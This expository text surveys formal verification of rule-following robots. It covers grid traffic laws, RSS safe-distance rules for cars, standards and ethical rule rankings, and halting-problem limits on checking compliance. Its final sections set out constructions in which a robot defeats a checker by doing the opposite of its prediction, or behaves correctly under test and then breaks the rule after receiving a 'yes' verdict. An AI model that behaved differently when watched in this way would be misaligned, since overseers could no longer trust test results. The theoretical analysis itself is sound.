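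### Traffic laws for robots on a grid

The setting is a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. At each time step, each of *m* robots either stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring square. Two robots collide if they occupy the same square. From time to time a robot receives a destination that the others don't know.

The first traffic law works even if the robots can't sense each other. It requires every robot to keep moving along one fixed route that visits each square of the grid once and returns to its start. The route enters each square from only one other square, so robots that start in different squares never collide. On an *n* by *n* grid, each robot can reach any destination within about *n*² steps, but on a 100 by 100 grid it might need nearly 10,000 steps to reach the square next to it.

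Robots travel much faster under the second law, but they must be able to detect each other from one square away. The law adds a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original grid. Its rows alternate between right and left, and its columns between down and up. The robot that reaches a junction first has priority, and if two arrive together, the one moving along a column goes first. A robot may change direction only a small, fixed number of times before it leaves the streets for the block that contains its destination.

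Inside the block, the robots go in single file to a fixed starting square and leave it one after another. Each must then reach a fixed exit square in the fewest possible steps, so every step brings it one square closer to the exit. A robot that left earlier is therefore always closer to the exit than one that left later, so the two can't be in the same square. The robots can still take different routes through the block to reach their own destinations.

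If the number of robots is at most proportional to the square root of *n*, a journey that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n* at worst. A journey of *n* steps can therefore take up to three times as long. The robots use very little energy during the extra time because they spend most of it standing still.

These theorems cover more than the proofs about single robots did. They guarantee that the robots both avoid each other and get their work done, whoever programmed them and wherever they are going. However, the theorems assume an idealised world in which the robots' movements are perfectly synchronised and, most importantly, every robot follows the rules.

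### A safe distance between cars

Roads are a harder test because cars travel at different speeds and share the space with human drivers. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, propose a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care, based on everyday rules such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

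They argue for proof over testing because testing would require too much driving. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and they want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Confirming that level of safety statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting again.

The simplest rule, for two cars in one lane, requires the follower to keep a gap large enough to avoid a collision even if the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower travels at speed *v* and the leader at speed *u*. The follower takes time *ρ* to respond, during which it might still be accelerating at up to *a*, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The leader brakes at a rate of at most *B*, where *B* is larger than *b*.

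The leader travels *u*²/(2*B*) before it stops. During its response time, the follower covers at most *vρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *aρ*. It then needs another (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) to stop. Once the two cars have the same speed, the leader is the slower one from then on and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end, and it is enough to check that some space remains when both cars are stationary. The minimum distance is the follower's total distance minus the leader's:

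    d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. In the worst case, it travels 5 + 0.25 metres before braking and 11²/8 = 15.125 metres while braking, a total of 20.375 metres. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 6.25 metres, so the follower needs a gap of 14.1 metres. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 5 metres, and the follower needs a gap of 15.4 metres.

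| Hardest braking by the leader | Gap at 10 m/s | Gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 14.1 m | 79.1 m |
| 10 m/s² | 15.4 m | 90.4 m |
| Unlimited | 20.4 m | 135.4 m |

A follower that assumes the leader can brake at no more than 8 m/s², when it can actually manage 10, would in the worst case at 10 m/s hit the stationary leader at about 3 m/s. The follower could avoid this risk by allowing for unlimited braking, which means treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic couldn't flow normally if everyone did that.

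RSS also specifies what the follower must do if the gap becomes too small, for instance because the leader slows down. After its response time, the follower must brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the gap is unsafe.

The proof that the follower never hits the leader is by induction. If the gap is safe now, it must become unsafe before the cars can touch. When it first becomes unsafe, the gap is still just long enough for the required braking to prevent a collision. The follower therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the leader and waits until it can safely drive on. The same argument then applies again, so the proof holds however long the drive lasts and doesn't require predicting the traffic.

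Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add similar rules for sideways movement and prove that cars on a multi-lane road never collide if they all comply. Each car applies the rules to every other car separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. Junctions and merging lanes need further rules about which car has priority.

Others have since examined RSS with formal tools. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that the rules prevent collisions along the direction of travel. It also converts the verified model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof, so the code is correct by construction. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats RSS as an ethical code, with an obligation not to drive aggressively and a permission to drive assertively. It restates the rules in deontic logic because nobody could derive their logical consequences directly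 from the original equations.

The theorem about two cars in a lane still depends on its assumptions. The follower's brakes must deliver *b* on the actual road surface, and the leader must not brake harder than *B* or reverse. The follower also needs correct measurements of the gap and of both speeds. It can test its own brakes, but it can't find out exactly how hard the car in front can brake.

### What designers may assume about other road users

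Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should settle such values, because these values determine what drivers may expect of each other. Some regulations already do. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) cites a German rule that lets designers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Under that rule, the follower in the example would need 15.4 metres.

The engineering association IEEE (2022) has published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that designers must consider when they build safety models for automated vehicles.

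The 2022 edition is still the active standard. An amendment, 2846a-2025, covers more scenarios and more kinds of road user. According to a status report by IEEE (2026), the approved draft was on sale in May 2026 and the formal version was due that summer. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, explains how to choose values for the assumptions and how to validate them.

The standard makes the premises of a safety proof explicit but can't ensure that they are true. According to IEEE's working-group page, it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system and leaves out errors of perception and prediction. Industry also largely chooses the premises. In May 2026 the working group's eight active voting members were all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators attended only occasionally, as observers.

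### Robots with different owners

A traffic law can work only if designers have a reason to build it in. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledges that the theory of social laws assumes that robots obey them, and that if each robot has a different designer, following some laws may be irrational. For example, a delivery company might gain by letting its robots push ahead of a competitor's on a crowded pavement.

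In *Designed to Cooperate*, Loke (2021) argues that separately owned machines sharing public spaces should cooperate first and consider alternatives only if problems arise. He wants designers to build in cooperation from the start, as they do with privacy and security. A delivery robot and a cleaning robot would make way for each other, and robots from different manufacturers would move in single file where a path narrows, even if this slowed them down.

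Loke derives two design principles from Immanuel Kant's view that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow. One is to try cooperation first. The other is for each machine to take the action it would prefer all the machines to take.

He illustrates them with the Stag Hunt game. Two hunters who cooperate catch a stag, worth *p* to each. A hunter who goes after a rabbit gets *q* regardless of what the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets only *r*, where *p* > *q* > *r*. Under both principles, the hunters catch the stag, which is the best outcome for both. The principles differ if the rabbits are worth more than the stag. In that case, hunters who cooperate first are both worse off, whereas hunters who ask what everyone should do each go after a rabbit.

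Cooperation is the best strategy in the original game only if the other hunter is likely enough to cooperate, although Loke calls it clearly the best. If the other hunter cooperates with probability *π*, hunting the stag is worth *πp* + (1 − *π*)*r* on average, which is more than *q* only if *π* is greater than (*q* − *r*)/(*p* − *r*). With *p* = 3, *q* = 2 and *r* = 0, the other hunter has to cooperate more than two times out of three. Loke does warn that a machine inclined to cooperate may lose out or be exploited by others.

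Certification could help, because a robot that may operate only among certified cooperators has good reason to cooperate too. Loke suggests something like a driving test for robots, and a city platform from which they would download local "cooperation rules". These rules would in effect be a social law. The tests probably couldn't cover every situation, as Loke concedes, so a certificate would be evidence that a robot cooperates, but not a guarantee.

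### Proving that an agent follows ranked rules

A proof could provide stronger grounds for certification. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, Mermet and Simon describe a method for proving that an agent's behaviour respects several rules that sometimes conflict. They distinguish moral rules, which define what is good or bad in a given context, from ethical rules, which rank the moral rules when they can't all be satisfied.

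In the main example, an agent controls traffic light 1 at a crossroads. One moral rule requires light 1 to be orange or red whenever light 2, on the other road, is green or orange. The other requires light 1 to always be green because it stands on a major road. The ethical rule gives priority to the first moral rule.

The method turns the ranked rules into conditions that must hold at all times. The higher rule applies whenever its context arises, and the lower rule applies when the higher one doesn't. If both apply and some value satisfies both, the agent must choose such a value. For the traffic light, this produces two conditions:

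- If light 2 is green or orange, light 1 is orange or red.
- If light 2 is red, light 1 is green.

Mermet and Simon then use an existing proof system for groups of agents. It describes each agent's behaviour as a tree of goals and automatically generates many small statements for a theorem prover to prove. Checking these separately avoids the rapid growth in the number of cases that limited the model checking of the NAO robot. However, the logic is only semi-decidable, so if the prover fails, there is no automatic way to tell whether the agent breaks the rule or the prover has missed a proof.

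The example also shows how a ranked code can go wrong. Taken literally, the second condition forbids light 1 from turning orange while light 2 is still red, so drivers on the major road would get no warning before the other road's light changed. The agent could be correctly proved to satisfy both conditions and still behave in a way that traffic engineers would not want.

Another of Mermet and Simon's examples is closer to the messages robots send each other. An agent has to answer two others, with one rule against hurtful answers and another against lying. The same method can rank these rules, but the proof would cover only the agent that answers.

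### Robots that break the law

Shoham and Tennenholtz end their 1995 paper by asking what happens if some agents disobey, and how vulnerable the society is to them. Researchers working on robust normative systems take up this question by studying how many agents, or which ones, can break a set of rules before the rules stop achieving their purpose.

By that standard, the first traffic law has no robustness. If one robot stops, the next one along the route can't sense it and drives into it. The second law works better when a robot stops, because the robots behind it can detect it and may stop as well. They don't collide, but they may never reach their destinations, so the law is no longer useful. A robot that drives the wrong way down a one-way street is more dangerous. If it is two squares from an oncoming robot, neither can detect the other, and on the next step both move into the square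 between them.

RSS tolerates more rule-breaking. In its proof for two cars in a lane, the only assumption about the lead car is that it doesn't brake too hard or reverse. Even if the lead car ignores every other rule, the follower won't hit it from behind.

A further rule requires a car to take evasive action if another car fails to respond properly, provided it can do so without breaking its basic duties towards anyone else. It plans the manoeuvre on the assumption that the offending car will carry on as it is. This may well prevent accidents, but it adds no guarantee, because the offender may do something else or there may be no safe manoeuvre. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway, which can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. They remark that a car could avoid such situations altogether only by staying parked.

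These rules guarantee less in mixed traffic than on a road where everyone complies. If all the cars follow RSS, there are no collisions, but if only one does, it is guaranteed only not to cause one. For a manufacturer facing a lawsuit, that weaker guarantee may be nearly as valuable, but a passenger can still die in an accident that somebody else caused.

### Rules that fail in combination

Even if every robot obeys the rules, the rules can work badly together. A rule to give way to robots coming from the right is sensible when two robots meet at a crossing. But if four arrive at once, one from each direction, each has another on its right and they all wait forever. Shoham and Tennenholtz mention that simple laws of this kind quickly lead to deadlocks, which is why their second law is so elaborate.

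Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a similar problem with a possible extra rule, that a car should speed up a little if another approaches fast from behind. The rule might prevent some accidents, but a car in the middle of a queue might then have to accelerate because of the car behind it and brake because of the car in front. The existing RSS rules avoid this conflict on roads where all lanes share the same geometry, because a car can satisfy every limit at once by obeying the strictest. On merging roads these rules can conflict, so they have to be adapted.

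Rules that don't contradict each other can still create a nuisance. In 2024, Waymo's driverless cars reportedly honked at one another in a San Francisco parking lot. Honking at a vehicle that comes too close is a reasonable precaution for a single car in traffic, but in a lot full of cars following the same rule, it can keep the neighbours awake without making anyone safer. A proof that the cars never collide would not have revealed this problem, because it doesn't cover noise. To catch it in advance, someone would have had to write a rule about noise and check it against many cars at once.

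Designers can look for contradictions automatically if they write all the rules in one formal language. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2021) provides such a language for traffic rules. It can describe road maps, the vehicles on them and how their positions change over time. A set of rules can be satisfied if some map and some arrangement of vehicles make all the formulas true. Bozga and Sifakis argue that whether such a combination exists is undecidable in general, even without the part of the language that deals with time, but they identify a reasonably expressive part of the map language for which an algorithm always finds the answer.

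## Halting-problem arguments against a general guarantee

Even when everyone agrees on a code and its rules are consistent, no algorithm can determine for every robot whether it obeys the code. Several proofs of this tie a robot's misbehaviour to an unrelated computation, so that the robot breaks the code only if the computation halts. No algorithm can predict for every computation whether it will halt, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

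### The engineer and the railway switch

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) arrive at such a case through a series of trolley problems. In the simplest, both tracks lead to people, so neither choice is right. In the next, a villainess at the switch is about to send the trolley towards some workers, and the only way to stop her is to shoot her. She has just decided to renounce evil, but nobody else can know that. In another, she is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted solid, so shooting her would injure her needlessly. A human would do no better than a robot in these cases, because either there is no right choice or nobody has the information to recognise it.

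In the last case, a robot guard has all the relevant information and as much time as it likes, so a lack of either cannot excuse a wrong decision. The railway repairs the switch and orders an automatic control for it. The programmer turns out to be the villainess, who claims to have repented, and she delivers the unit in person with its source code. The guard must decide whether to detain her. If the software never sends a train onto a track that is closed for the workers, the guard must eventually release her and let her install it. If there is any input on which the software does so, the guard must keep her in custody.

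Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm makes the right choice in every case. This remains true if the engineer truthfully promises that her program always finishes quickly, in a time proportional to the length of its input. The promise seems helpful because it rules out infinite loops. But take any program Q, and suppose that the switch software works as follows:

1. It receives a sequence of signals and counts them. Call the number *n*.
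2. It runs Q for *n* steps.
3. If Q has stopped by then, it sends the train to the workers' track. Otherwise it sends the train to the empty track.

This software always finishes quickly. If Q never stops, every train goes to the empty track. If Q stops after 5,000 steps, the software is harmless for sequences of fewer than 5,000 signals and deadly for sequences of 5,000 or more. The software is therefore safe exactly when Q never stops. A guard that always classified such software correctly would solve the halting problem.

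The guard can still avoid releasing a guilty engineer. It can detain the engineer while it tries longer and longer sequences, and if the software is dangerous, it will eventually find a deadly one. If the software is safe, the search never ends, so the guard will hold an innocent engineer forever.

Englert and colleagues describe the situation as "admittedly artificial". They point out that undecidability concerns the worst case, so their theorem does not show how often a guard would go wrong. They doubt this question has a simple answer, because there are infinitely many programs and what counts as "most" of them depends on the encoding. They make no claim about whether a human guard would do better.

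A military version of the problem is closer to robot-to-robot interactions. In this scenario, self-driving cars travel in convoys, and terrorists have tampered with the software of some of them to cause crashes. The army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles and inspect their autopilots. A drone must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. The same proof shows that every such drone will fail to identify the right choice in some cases.

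The difficulty comes partly from the choice of rule. No algorithm can follow a code that requires a robot to detain the engineer if her software is dangerous and release her if it isn't. A robot could easily obey a rule that nobody may install software without a proof of its safety, because checking a finished proof is mechanical. Some honest engineers would fail to find a proof and lose the contract, but software with a valid proof would not send a train towards the workers. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar rule for approving intelligent machines, under which the producer would have to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification.

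They also worry that governments will misuse their theorem to excuse a war crime as a weapon's "provably" unavoidable malfunction. A government that had deployed the weapon without such a proof could hardly make that excuse.

### A robot that misbehaves when a computation ends

The guard has to judge somebody else's software. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann prove a corresponding theorem about people judging the robot itself. For any non-trivial robot property, no algorithm can tell, for every robot with potentially unbounded memory, whether the robot's actions always have that property.

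The definition of "non-trivial" requires a robot whose actions always have the property. It must also be possible to replace these actions with others at the start of any later cycle, so that the robot keeps running but has a non-zero probability of eventually acting without the property. The replacement leaves the robot's sensing and reasoning unchanged.

The corridor rule meets this definition. Robot A can obey it by sending "wait" whenever a person is in the corridor, and replacing this behaviour with an unconditional "clear" would break the rule sooner or later. Now take any computing machine M and give A this program:

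    start:   good = true; load machine M

    repeat:
      sense: read the corridor sensor
      plan:  if good is true and a person is there, choose "wait"
             otherwise, choose "clear"
      act:   send the chosen message
             if good is true, run M for 100 more steps
             if M has now stopped, set good to false

Running only 100 steps at a time ensures that every cycle ends and that A always sends something.

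If M never stops, "good" stays true and A obeys the rule forever. If M stops after exactly a million steps, A changes at the end of its 10,000th cycle. From then on it sends "clear" whatever the sensor reading, and it breaks the rule as soon as a person is in the corridor. So A always obeys the rule if and only if M never stops. An algorithm that could correctly determine whether any given robot always obeys the rule could therefore also determine whether any given M stops, and no algorithm can do that.

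Watching robot A work cannot show that it will always obey its ethical constraints, because a robot that is about to violate them could also have completed ten thousand perfect cycles.

The theorem holds even if every robot must run a "structured" program. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann define this as a program in which each block of the planning step first computes and then specifies an action, and the acting step carries out that action faithfully. The program in their proof can have this form, so a restriction on programs must do more than make them readable to avoid the theorem.

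### How much the proof depends on unlimited memory

M may produce more and more data as it runs, and A has to store all of it. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann say that the proof depends crucially on this assumption, which they consider too strong in practice, even though a modern robot may have many terabytes of memory. With a fixed memory, the question is decidable in principle. They therefore present the theorem as showing the limits that a checker may approach.

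The word "always" matters as much as the memory. Suppose that A completes ten cycles a second and that the warehouse will scrap it after ten years. A can then run M for about 316 billion steps. A computer that simulates a billion steps a second could run them all in a little over five minutes, which would show whether M stops during A's working life. A ten-year guarantee for this robot therefore takes little computation, although a guarantee that lasts forever may be impossible to obtain.

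This shortcut works because M does not use sensor readings. If the hidden computation depended on A's sensor readings, the checker might have to follow every possible sequence of them, and even two possible readings per cycle give more than a billion sequences after 30 cycles.

Similar limits apply to neural networks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Agarwal's proof that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all possible inputs is undecidable for architectures that can run any program, and NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which pass each input through once without loops. An NP-hard check is at least as hard as finding a useful social law.

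### A version of Rice's theorem for robots

The 2021 proof mixes parts of two programs, which may make no sense for robots of different designs or brands. It also uses a rather special definition of "non-trivial". *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) proves a result much closer to Rice's theorem. There, a property is non-trivial if at least one robot has it and at least one does not.

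They describe a robot entirely by what it does. In each cycle, it reads a situation *s* and produces an output *b*, which may be "nil", meaning that it does nothing. Its life is an endless stream of such pairs:

    (s0, b0) (s1, b1) (s2, b2) ...

A robot's behaviour is the set of all streams it might produce in the situations it can meet. A property corresponds to a set of permitted streams, and a robot has the property if every stream in its behaviour is permitted. Each cycle has a fixed limit on the number of instructions, so a robot can't delay its response indefinitely.

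The proof also needs idle robots, whose output is always "nil". They all look the same from outside, but an idle robot can run a computation internally, a few steps per cycle. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume that designers can combine an idle robot with any other robot in either of these ways:

- The combined robot idles until the internal computation stops, and then starts working as the other robot.
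- The combined robot works as the other robot until the internal computation stops, and then idles forever.

The theorem covers only properties that are "regular", which means that they meet both of these conditions:

- If a stream breaks the rule, adding a finite period of idling at the beginning does not repair it.
- If a stream that consists only of idling breaks the rule, adding a finite period of any activity at the beginning does not repair it.

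Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove that no algorithm can decide, for every robot, whether it has a given regular and non-trivial property. A trivial property is easy to decide, since the answer is the same for every robot.

To prove the theorem, take a robot G that has the property, a robot N that lacks it, and any machine M. The next step depends on whether a robot that idles forever has the property.

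**If idling forever is permitted**, we can build a robot that idles while it simulates M and becomes N if M stops. If M never stops, the robot idles forever and has the property. If M stops, the robot can produce one of N's forbidden streams. The initial idling doesn't make that stream acceptable, so the robot lacks the property. The corridor rule permits idling forever, because a silent robot never sends "clear". Under this rule, the robot would stay silent while it simulated M and send "clear" in every cycle after M stopped.

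If idling forever breaks the rule, a robot can be built that behaves like the compliant robot G while it simulates the program M, and goes idle if M halts. If M never halts, the robot keeps behaving like G and so satisfies the rule. If M halts, the robot can end up idling forever, which breaks the rule despite its earlier good behaviour. For example, suppose robot A must report its position at least once every hundred cycles. A would report on time while it simulated M, then never report again once M had halted.

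The robot therefore has the property exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that correctly decided whether any given robot has the property would solve the halting problem, whether or not idling is permitted.

The internal computation does not depend on the robot's inputs, so M stops either in every run or in none. The proof also assumes that a robot that starts late can still meet every situation it could have met at the start. If only one person ever enters the corridor, and does so in the first minute, a robot that waits an hour before sending its false "clear" breaks no rule.

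The robots still need somewhere to run M. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume that the robots either have universal processors, as powerful as a Turing machine, or can send the computation to an outside agent in "the cloud", which reports back if M stops. The second option extends the theorem to very simple robots, but it still requires unlimited memory, now in the cloud instead of the robot. A checker judging such a robot would also have to know what the outside agent was computing, since the robot might contain little more than an instruction to wait for a message.

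Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that the proof also means no algorithm can produce a list that eventually includes every obedient robot and never includes a disobedient one. But a computer can list all the valid proofs in a formal system. If the system proved only true statements and contained a proof for every obedient robot, the computer could use those proofs to produce exactly this list. So in any formal system that proves only true statements, some robots obey the code although no proof of their obedience exists. An algorithm can still produce an endless list of robots with proofs, but the list will leave out some obedient ones. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* reaches a related limit through Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

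### Which rules are regular?

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen state that it is easy to see that being ethical and being legal are regular, but they don't work through an example. Applying their definition to sample rules by hand suggests that it suits most prohibitions but not every duty, though this analysis is not a published result.

The corridor rule is regular. If A sends "clear" while a person is in the corridor, it breaks the rule no matter how long it idled beforehand. Idling never breaks this rule, so the condition about streams of pure idling holds automatically. The rule about reporting every hundred cycles is also regular, although it imposes a duty. The duty recurs, so past reports can't make up for permanent silence.

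The rule "Deliver the medicine at least once" appears to fail the definition because earlier activity can make a forbidden stream of idling permissible. A robot that idles forever breaks the rule, but one that delivers the medicine and then idles forever does not. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this duty as it stands, or to a longer code that contains it, even if all the other rules are prohibitions.

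The duty is still undecidable despite this gap. A robot could idle while it simulates M and deliver the medicine only if M stops. It would fulfil its duty exactly when M stops, so an algorithm that judged every robot correctly would again solve the halting problem. Obedience now corresponds to stopping, so an observer who runs M for long enough can confirm that an obedient robot of this kind will deliver the medicine, but may never find out that a disobedient one won't.

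The answer changes if the deadline is counted from the start. For example, say a robot must begin its delivery within its first ten cycles and its sensor has two possible readings. There are only 1,024 possible sequences of ten readings, and a checker can run the program on each of them. Every cycle ends after a limited number of instructions, so the checker always finishes. Its answer is always right if every sequence of readings can occur. Some robots meet this deadline and others don't, so the property is non-trivial but decidable, and the theorem would be false without the regularity condition.

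Prohibitions can fail the definition in the same way. If a robot must send nothing during its first ten cycles, sending a message in the third breaks the rule, but idling for ten cycles first would delay the message until it was allowed.

| Rule | Regular? | Can an algorithm judge every robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Never send "clear" while a person is in the corridor | Yes | No |
| Report at least once every 100 cycles | Yes | No |
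| Deliver the medicine at least once | No | No |
| Begin the delivery within the first ten cycles | No | Yes |
| Send nothing during the first ten cycles | No | Yes |

Most rules that people want robots to follow apply for as long as the robot runs. For example, "Begin a delivery within ten cycles of every request" is regular because a robot that goes idle will miss the next request, no matter how many it has already met. The exceptions are therefore unlikely to help a hospital much, but they show that the paper's claim about ethical and legal codes in general needs more argument.

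### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, draws a much stronger conclusion. He argues that the halting problem prevents certain machines from reproducing human moral reasoning, and so from being moral agents. These machines represent moral principles explicitly and infer them from the bottom up, using examples or experience rather than a designer's rules. The argument would therefore not apply to a robot like that of Bringsjord and colleagues, which reasons from a code that humans have chosen.

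Passamonti uses a military drone to illustrate the problem. The drone's moral reasoning might run forever without producing a decision, whereas he assumes that a human operator always decides.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the halting problem. No method can predict for every program whether it will stop, but this drone's reasoning may still stop. Its designers can also add a timer so that the drone holds its fire if it hasn't decided within two seconds. The robot in van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's proof may run a computation that never ends, yet it still sends a message in every cycle.

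Rice's theorem doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only properties that depend entirely on a machine's inputs and outputs, and being moral may not be such a property. Two drones could make the same choice in every situation, one by weighing the harm to civilians and the other by looking up the answer in a table. Passamonti is concerned with moral reasoning, so he has particular reason to treat these drones differently.

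He could reply that a drone that stops deliberating when its time runs out has decided without finishing its moral reasoning. But human operators also run out of time, and the premise that they always decide doesn't imply that they always decide correctly. To separate humans from machines this way, he would have to show that humans can reliably answer questions that no algorithm can. Englert and colleagues deliberately avoid this claim when they discuss the guard. Fox offers the physical Church–Turing thesis as a reason to doubt it. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can. It is unproven, but if true, it applies to the operator's brain as well as to the drone.

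## Why a robot can defeat any checker it can consult

If a robot can ask a checker what the robot is about to do, it can make the checker wrong by doing the opposite, without needing a hidden computation. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann use this idea to prove a theorem about the messages robots send each other. The proof doesn't use the halting problem, so it also covers checkers that aren't algorithms. But it works only if the robot can consult the checker or compute the checker's answer itself.

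### What the robots know about each other

In this model, each robot has a unique identity that others can use to look up its program, though real robots may not have such reliable identities. A robot can read the program and internal state of any robot it may try to influence, along with the data that describe that robot's situation. Several robots can run the same program.

Robot A "targets" robot B when each knows that the other is present and A intends to send B a disruptive message. In the model, an observer can recognise when this happens and has access to both robots' programs and current data, so missing information can't explain a wrong verdict.

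All the robots share a list of exceptional situations, such as approaching a traffic light or working in an operating theatre. In a listed situation, B can choose between an action that the observer prefers and one that the observer doesn't. If A targets B there, A's message may depend only on B's program, internal state and situation, not on A's own memory. This restriction is strange for an emergency, but it lets the checker work out A's message from A's program without knowing A's internal state.

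Programs in the model are also "fair", meaning that any instruction eligible to run has a non-zero chance of running, so a message that A's program contains for some situation doesn't stay unsent forever. Programmers can combine pieces of valid programs into new ones as long as every cycle still ends, and every valid program runs on some robot. The robots don't learn, but van Leeuwen and Wiedermann point out that a result about robots that can't learn also holds for robots that can but don't.

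In the original corridor example, only A could see the person. In the model, A's message has to depend on B's record of the situation, so suppose a sensor now reports the person to both robots. A still must not send "clear", because the rule applies to A's message whatever B does with it.

### Asking the checker and doing the opposite

The checker takes as input the sender's program, the receiver's program, the receiver's internal state and the receiver's situation. It returns "yes" if the sender's message will obey the code and "no" if it won't. It must always return one of these two answers within finite time, and give the same answer whenever the inputs are the same. It can use any method to do this, and can even be an oracle that nobody knows how to build.

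An interaction property is non-trivial if, in at least one exceptional situation, there are two instructions where sending one obeys the code and sending the other breaks it, whichever robot is the sender. For example, when a person is in the corridor, sending "wait" obeys the code and sending "clear" breaks it.

Now take any working robot program and change what it does when it targets a robot B that is waiting at the occupied corridor:

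    if B's program is longer than this one:
        do what the original program did
    otherwise:
        ask the checker whether a robot running B's program
            would send this B a permitted message
        if the answer is "yes", send "clear"
        if the answer is "no", send "wait"

The new program, A, asks the checker about B's program rather than its own. If B's program always sends "wait" here, the checker answers "yes" and A breaks the rule by sending "clear". The checker hasn't failed, though, because an observer who asks it about A's message to B can still get the correct answer, "no".

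The checker fails when A meets another robot that also runs program A. A asks the checker whether a robot running program A would send this robot a permitted message, so the question is about the message A itself is about to choose. If the checker returns "yes", A sends "clear", which the rule forbids. If it returns "no", A sends "wait", which the rule permits. An observer who asks the checker the same question gets the same wrong answer.

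| Program of the robot that A meets | Checker's answer to A | A's message | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends "wait" | Yes | "clear" | Yes |
| Always sends "clear" | No | "wait" | Yes |
| Program A | Yes | "clear" | No |
| Program A | No | "wait" | No |

Any answer a checker gives about two copies of A is wrong, so no checker can be right about all robots. This failure can occur in practice, because the fairness assumption ensures a non-zero chance that two copies will meet in this way and that the message will be sent.

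The proof shows that the checker gives one wrong answer about one kind of encounter. Adding a harmless line to A gives a new program that defeats the checker in the same way, so the checker fails on infinitely many programs. But this doesn't show that a checker would often fail on robots that anyone wants to build.

Strachey's short proof about halting and an argument against virus detectors in *Cure of Computer Viruses* have the same form. In the virus argument, a program called "contradictory-virus" runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector doesn't classify it as a virus. If the detector does, the program infects nothing and so isn't a virus. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann add a second robot to this pattern. Their robot A can read its own program in a copy that it meets, so it doesn't need to contain a description of itself.

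### Why limited memory doesn't block the proof

The halting-problem proof needed a robot with room for an ever-growing computation, but this proof requires very little of the robot. The theorem is that no "feasible" checker is always right. A checker is feasible if each call finishes within time and memory limits that depend on the size of its inputs. These limits are meant to let a robot run the checker on board.

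A compares the length of B's program with its own to limit the memory it needs. If A's program takes up one megabyte, A needs at most another megabyte to store B's, plus whatever memory the checker uses on inputs of that size. A copy of A has the same length, so it passes the comparison and A consults the checker.

Read literally, the definition of "feasible" excludes almost nothing. There are only finitely many inputs of any given size, so every algorithm that always finishes has a longest running time for that size, even if it is a billion years. The proof actually requires A to get the checker's answer before it has to send a message. Suppose every robot has one terabyte of memory and the checker needs ten. A can't run this checker on board, so the proof works only if A can consult it remotely. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also state a version for robots with no memory limit, in which no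 checker, feasible or not, is always right.

### Waiting for the verdict

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen consider a verifier that reads the robot's whole program and then tests it in rounds. In each round, the verifier presents a situation that the robot could actually meet, and the robot responds. After finitely many rounds, the verifier stops and declares whether the robot always obeys the rule. The robot can follow the verifier's progress throughout and learns the verdict.

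For the corridor rule, their construction produces a robot that stays silent until the verifier stops. The robot then sends "clear" in every cycle if the verdict is "yes", and stays silent forever if it is "no".

A "yes" is clearly wrong, because the robot will break the rule once somebody is in the corridor. A "no" is harder to refute. After a "no", the robot obeys the rule for the rest of that run, but "no" means only that it breaks the rule in some possible run. A different test might have ended with a "yes", and the robot would then have broken the rule.

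Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore require the verifier to be consistent. If it returns "no" after one test of a robot, it must return "no" after every other test it could have chosen for that robot. The robot then never receives a "yes", so it never sends "clear", even in runs where nobody tests it, and the "no" is wrong as well. They prove the same result for every property that is regular and non-trivial in the sense of their undecidability theorem. For example, if a rule forbids a robot to idle forever, the robot works properly during the test and goes idle after a "yes".

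The consistency requirement, which they call "quite strong", seems to add nothing to the requirement that the verifier always be right. A robot either obeys the rule in all its runs or it doesn't, so a verifier that is right after every test must give the same verdict on that robot every time. The strong requirement is that, after a finite test of one run, the verifier must give a correct verdict on all possible runs.

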